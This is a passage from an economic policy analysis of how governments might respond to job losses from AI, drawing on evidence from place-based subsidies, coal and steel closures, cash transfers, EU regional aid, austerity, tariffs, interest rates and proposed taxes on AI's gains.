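| Cash and tax breaks | $196,000 | $980,000 | $653,000 |
| TVA | $77,000 | $385,000 | $257,000 |
| Business services | $34,000 | $170,000 | $113,000 |

These costs are less alarming if the gain lasts. Bartik calculates that a job paying $60,000 adds $12,000 a year to residents' earnings, which is worth $400,000 today if it continues forever. That assumption is generous, but there is some evidence of long-lasting effects. From 1936, Mississippi leased factories for $1 a year to northern manufacturers, mostly textile firms that hired women. Freedman (2017), cited by Bartik, found that the share of women in the labor force rose by up to 4 percentage points in the counties that gained plants. The share was still higher in 1980, although most of the plants had closed by 1960 or soon after.

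State and local governments largely ignore these findings in their current spending. The Upjohn Institute, where Bartik works, estimates that state and local incentives totaled $77 billion a year in 2023–24, most of it in cash. Distressed places typically get less than 15% of state economic development money. Michigan's package for a Ford battery plant came to almost $700,000 per job at the plant.

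### Regions that lost coal and steel

Germany closed the coal mines of the Ruhr over about sixty years, closing the last in December 2018. Subsidies let the industry shrink mainly through early retirement and transfers between mines, not mass layoffs. This probably spared many miners the lasting losses that Pennsylvania's displaced workers suffered, but it was expensive, and unemployment in the Ruhr is still above the German average. A government can manage a closure this way when a few large employers control the jobs and the decline is foreseeable. Clerical jobs are spread across many thousands of employers, so there is no equivalent of a mining company to subsidize. Early retirement could still suit some clerks in their sixties.

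American steel towns had no such plan when their mills closed in the early 1980s, and some recovered much better than others. Bartik compares the Lehigh Valley in Pennsylvania with Youngstown, Ohio, and Pittsburgh with Cleveland. The Lehigh Valley had been building industrial parks since 1959, which now house more than 400 businesses with over 20,000 workers. Its leaders also obtained state money for new firms and research. Youngstown's civic groups were so closely tied to steel that they lobbied for tariffs instead of agreeing on a plan for other industries. Pittsburgh's two main universities worked with local politicians to attract technology companies, with more than $280 million from the state. Cleveland's institutions mostly supported existing industries.

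Researchers chose these cases after seeing how they turned out, so luck or location may explain part of the difference. The Lehigh Valley, for example, is close to New York and Philadelphia. Pittsburgh's success also came too late for many workers, whose earnings losses were still large five years after they were laid off. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* describes a similar recovery after the China shock, which came through new and mostly younger workers.

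### When to help places and when to help people

Bartik gives two reasons why helping people leave a town with too few jobs often fails, though it might seem the cheaper option. First, even when someone else pays for the move, people give up nearby relatives, friends and free child care. Half of Americans live within 30 miles of where they were born. Second, those who leave stop spending money in local shops and buying local houses, which hurts the people who stay. Between 2000 and 2014–18, the number of people aged 25 to 54 in Flint, Michigan, fell by 19%, and the employment rate for that age group went from 1 percentage point below the national average to 5 points below.

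Aid to a place therefore makes most sense where many people are out of work and unlikely to move, and where the area lacks something public money can supply. It should also come with help getting residents hired, or newcomers will take most of the jobs.

AI's likely effects fit these conditions badly. Digital Planet projects heavy losses from AI in areas that include Washington, Denver and Cambridge, Massachusetts, which were among the five largest labor markets that Bartik classed as booming before the pandemic. The distressed areas are concentrated in the South, Appalachia and other places with relatively few exposed office jobs, so aid based on past distress would mostly miss the places that lose jobs to AI. Using exposure scores instead would send aid to prosperous cities, where few of the new jobs would go to residents without work.

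Small places that depend on one large office are the main exception, since a closure would leave them with the same problem as a furniture town. Governments could reserve aid for places where employment has fallen, but they would have to act quickly. Bartik cites research on recessions by Hershbein and Stuart (2020), which found that an area losing 5% more of its jobs than the national average had an employment rate 2 points lower a decade later.

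### Low pay and suicide

Aid to people can reduce deaths as well as poverty. *Can Labor Market Policies Reduce Deaths of Despair?* (Dow, Godøy and colleagues, 2025) compared US states that raised their minimum wage, or their supplement to the earned income tax credit, with states that did not. The credit is a payment through the tax system to people with low earnings. A 10% rise in the minimum wage reduced non-drug suicides among adults with little education by about 3%, and a similar rise in the tax credit also reduced them. Neither policy had a significant effect on deaths from drugs or alcohol.

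Comparing states over time gives reasonably good evidence, because a national change in mental health would affect both groups of states. The difference between suicides and overdoses also fits Ruhm's argument that overdoses depend heavily on the drug supply. Income support may still help with overdoses when it replaces lost wages. The deaths linked to industrial robots rose less in states with more generous benefits.

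Neither policy helps a clerk who cannot find work. A clerk whose new job pays $36,000 earns about $17 an hour, already above the minimum wage in most states. The federal tax credit is also much smaller for people without children at home, which would exclude many displaced clerks in their fifties. These policies would do more for a cook or cleaner whose hours fall after an office closes.

### Cash for families with children

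Cash payments quickly reduce child poverty. In 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit from $2,000 to as much as $3,600 per child and extended the full amount to parents with little or no income. Child poverty, by the Census Bureau measure that counts taxes and benefits, fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, then rose to 12.4% in 2022 after the expansion ended. Other pandemic payments also contributed to the fall.

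The effect of cash on children's development is less clear. Baby's First Years, a US randomized trial, gave some low-income mothers of newborns $333 a month and others $20. When the children were four, the two groups did not differ significantly in language, behavior or brain activity. Larger payments may do more. After the Eastern Cherokee tribe in North Carolina began sharing casino profits with its members, children from the poorest households completed roughly one extra year of school by age 21 if their household received about $4,000 more a year.

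Neither group of families had just lost a good job, so the evidence applies only loosely to AI. A displaced worker's family needs money to keep its home and routine, and providing that may be easier than overcoming poverty that began before a child was born. Denmark's experience suggests this, because benefits replaced most of the income that displaced textile workers lost while some of them were having children. Forecasters can be confident that monthly payments would reduce poverty after AI layoffs, but not that they would improve school results.

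### Regional funds, compensation and votes

The European Union gives far more regional aid to areas where output per person is below 75% of the EU average. An area at 74% is much like one at 76%, so comparing them shows what the aid does. *Paying Off Populism* (Gold and Lehr, 2025) used this threshold and two related comparisons to study European Parliament elections. The aid lowered the far right's vote share by about 2.5 percentage points, had no effect on the far left's, and raised trust in democratic institutions. Albanese, Barone and de Blasio compared Italian towns on either side of an eligibility border and found that more EU money cut the populist vote in 2013 by about 9%.

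The Kiel Institute estimates the effect at half a point for every €100 of aid per person. That may be too high to use in a forecast, because qualifying areas received over €1,000 more per person than other areas in each funding period.

Not every study finds an effect. Gold and Lehr cite work by Crescenzi and colleagues on the border between Wales and England, where EU funds did not change the Brexit vote on average. The funds reduced hostility to the EU only where they had improved the job market.

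*A False Promise for the Left Behind* (Lang and Lattmann, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Lang and Lattmann used the same 75% threshold with surveys of 1.4 million Europeans and found that regional aid reduced hostility to the EU only among people with senior jobs, high incomes or more education. Companies apply for the money and managers run the projects, so other workers may never notice it. In an experiment, telling Germans about the policy changed opinions among the same groups and hardly anyone else. People exposed to AI are often educated, but regional aid would not necessarily win them over, because a laid-off financial analyst, for example, no longer works at the company receiving the grant.

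Taking help away seems to have a larger effect than giving it. The British government began cutting welfare spending in 2010, and by 2015 spending per person had fallen by 23% in the average district and by up to 46% in the worst affected. The poorest areas had the largest cuts. Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, found that these cuts raised support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the EU, by 3.5 to 11.9 percentage points. He calculates that without the cuts the Leave vote in 2016 would have been at least 6 points lower, and Remain would probably have won.

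The evidence that the cuts shifted political support is good, because Fetzer also followed individuals over time. For example, people in social housing who lost money for having a spare bedroom became more likely to support the party after the rule took effect. The 6-point estimate is less certain because he inferred it from the close link between an area's support for the party and its Leave vote. If the pattern holds for AI, cutting unemployment benefits during a wave of layoffs would be politically riskier than failing to create a new program.

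Generous compensation may not make recipients more likely to vote. During the 2018–19 trade war, the US government paid farmers who had lost sales abroad, but its formula overpaid some and underpaid others depending on which crops they grew. Malhotra and a co-author studied more than 165,000 affected voters and found that better compensation had a negligible effect on Republican farmers' turnout in the midterms. Farmers already tended to support the president, so there may have been little left to gain.

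### Tariffs that won votes without restoring jobs

The 2018–19 tariffs were meant to help many of the places that Chinese imports had damaged. The average US tariff on Chinese goods rose from 3.1% to 21%. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) compared commuting zones whose industries received more protection with those whose industries received less, and found no gain in employment or earnings by 2023. Protected companies' sales revenue rose, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices, and the companies spent much more on new machinery than on extra workers.

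Import tariffs still raised Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote by an average of 0.8 points in 2020 and 2024, while foreign retaliation and farm subsidies had almost no net effect. The whole trade war added about 1.1 points in the zones that Chinese imports had hit hardest and 0.5 points elsewhere. Autor and colleagues calculate that without it, he would have lost Michigan and Wisconsin in 2024 but still won the presidency by carrying Pennsylvania by about 4,000 votes.

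Autor and colleagues think that voters in protected areas were rewarding a president who had confronted China on their behalf. That is an inference from the pattern of votes, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that voters mistook the tariffs for an economic success. People in protected areas were no more likely to say that their household income had risen. In a 2019 poll, 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs even though 60% agreed that American consumers were paying for them.

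A politician could gain support in the same way by blocking data centers or restricting what companies may automate, even if no clerk got her job back. A remedy could also work without gaining much support. Wage insurance more than paid for itself, but it reached so few people that hardly any voters would have noticed. An analyst should therefore judge a remedy by its effect on employment and earnings, and forecast its popularity separately.

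### Interest rates and national transfers

The Economic Innovation Group points out that interest-rate cuts work better against a broad shock than a local one. Lower rates encourage people to buy houses and cars and businesses to invest, which creates jobs.

Interest rate cuts repair more of the damage when job losses are spread evenly across places. By the group's estimates, the ten places hit hardest by each shock are 5.8 times as exposed as the average place to Chinese imports, but only 1.2 times as exposed to AI. Suppose each shock eliminated 1% of jobs in the average place, losses matched exposure, and lower rates restored 1% everywhere. The worst-hit places would still be short of 4.8% of their jobs after the China shock but only 0.2% after the AI shock. Rate cuts would work less well against AI job losses if those losses are more concentrated than exposure. Digital Planet expects Washington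 to lose 11.3% of its jobs and the country about 6%, so a cut that restored 6% everywhere would leave Washington 5.3% short.

The larger doubt is that firms may meet the extra demand with AI instead of staff. New jobs would then be in work that AI cannot yet do, such as building and care, and many people would need training to move into it. Lower rates also make it cheaper to build data centers. The Federal Reserve may be unable to cut rates much if the rush to buy AI equipment keeps inflation high.

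Rate cuts are still worthwhile, because preventing a slump would shorten displaced workers' job searches. But nobody has tested them against a technology that replaces office workers, and they work better alongside other help than in place of it.

National transfers, such as unemployment benefits or payments to all households, suit job losses spread across the country better than they suited the China shock, because the government does not have to choose which towns to help. A laid-off accountant in Denver and a laid-off secretary in Tallahassee can claim on the same terms. During the China shock, federal and state benefits replaced little of what exposed places lost because the programs were small, not because paying people directly is a flawed approach.

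The federal government would have to provide most of the money. Bartik reports that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment costs state and local governments the equivalent of more than 3% of their tax revenue, partly because people pay less tax. States generally have to balance their budgets, so if AI caused job losses in many of them at once, they would cut services just as more people needed them.

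### Proposals to share AI's gains

Some of the people building AI have called for higher taxes to spread its benefits. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the answer would involve taxing people like him and perhaps AI companies in particular. In 2026 OpenAI suggested relying more on taxes on capital, including corporate income, large capital gains and possibly lasting profits from AI. None of these ideas has been tested as a remedy for AI job losses.

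Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, worked out what such taxes would need to do. In their model, some workers do tasks that AI can take over, some help build AI, and others, such as nurses, do neither. Replaceable workers must compete with AI on price, so their wages fall as it gets cheaper, while the wages of those who build it rise. During this transition, the model's equations imply:

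Builders' wage ÷ replaceable workers' wage = (a constant × AI's productivity) ^ (1 ÷ builders' share of the cost of making AI)

If builders account for half of that cost, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the pay ratio. Because the economy grows, a tax on builders can compensate the replaceable workers and still leave everyone better off than before AI.

How high the tax must go depends on its aim. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal numbers of each type of worker, that replaceable workers start on $50,000 and builders on $100,000:

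| Stage | Replaceable workers' pay | Builders' pay | Tax on builders to keep replaceable workers at $50,000 | Tax on builders to share the gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $40,000 | $140,000 | 7% | 14% |
| Later | $35,000 | $300,000 | 5% | 26% |

Protecting only the old living standard eventually gets easier, because a small share of a very high wage is enough to pay for it, but sharing the gains equally requires a tax that keeps rising.

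If one company controls AI, its profits could also help pay for assistance, but Jackson and Kanik find that they are too small at first to compensate everyone who loses. A government that relied entirely on those profits could lack enough money until after the layoffs.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Its workers may be paid less, but they never become unemployed. People work the same amount however heavily the government taxes them, and nobody moves abroad to avoid the tax. Workers alone make AI, without chips or data centers, so when AI companies compete, there are no owners of capital to tax. In reality, much of the income from AI goes to such owners. That is a reason to take OpenAI's suggestion about capital taxes seriously, even though the model cannot assess it.

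The evidence on paying a dividend to everyone is better. Alaska has shared its oil wealth with its residents since 1982, usually paying each person between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Jones and Marinescu found that this did not reduce the share of Alaskans with jobs, although more people worked part-time. Payments of this size therefore seem unlikely to reduce employment, but they are far too small to replace a salary. A dividend of $1,000 for every American would cost about $340 billion a year and give a displaced secretary about 2% of a $44,000 salary. Paying that full salary for a year to all 610,000 workers in the earlier illustration would cost about $27 billion. The targeted payment is far cheaper, but it requires officials to decide who lost a job to AI.
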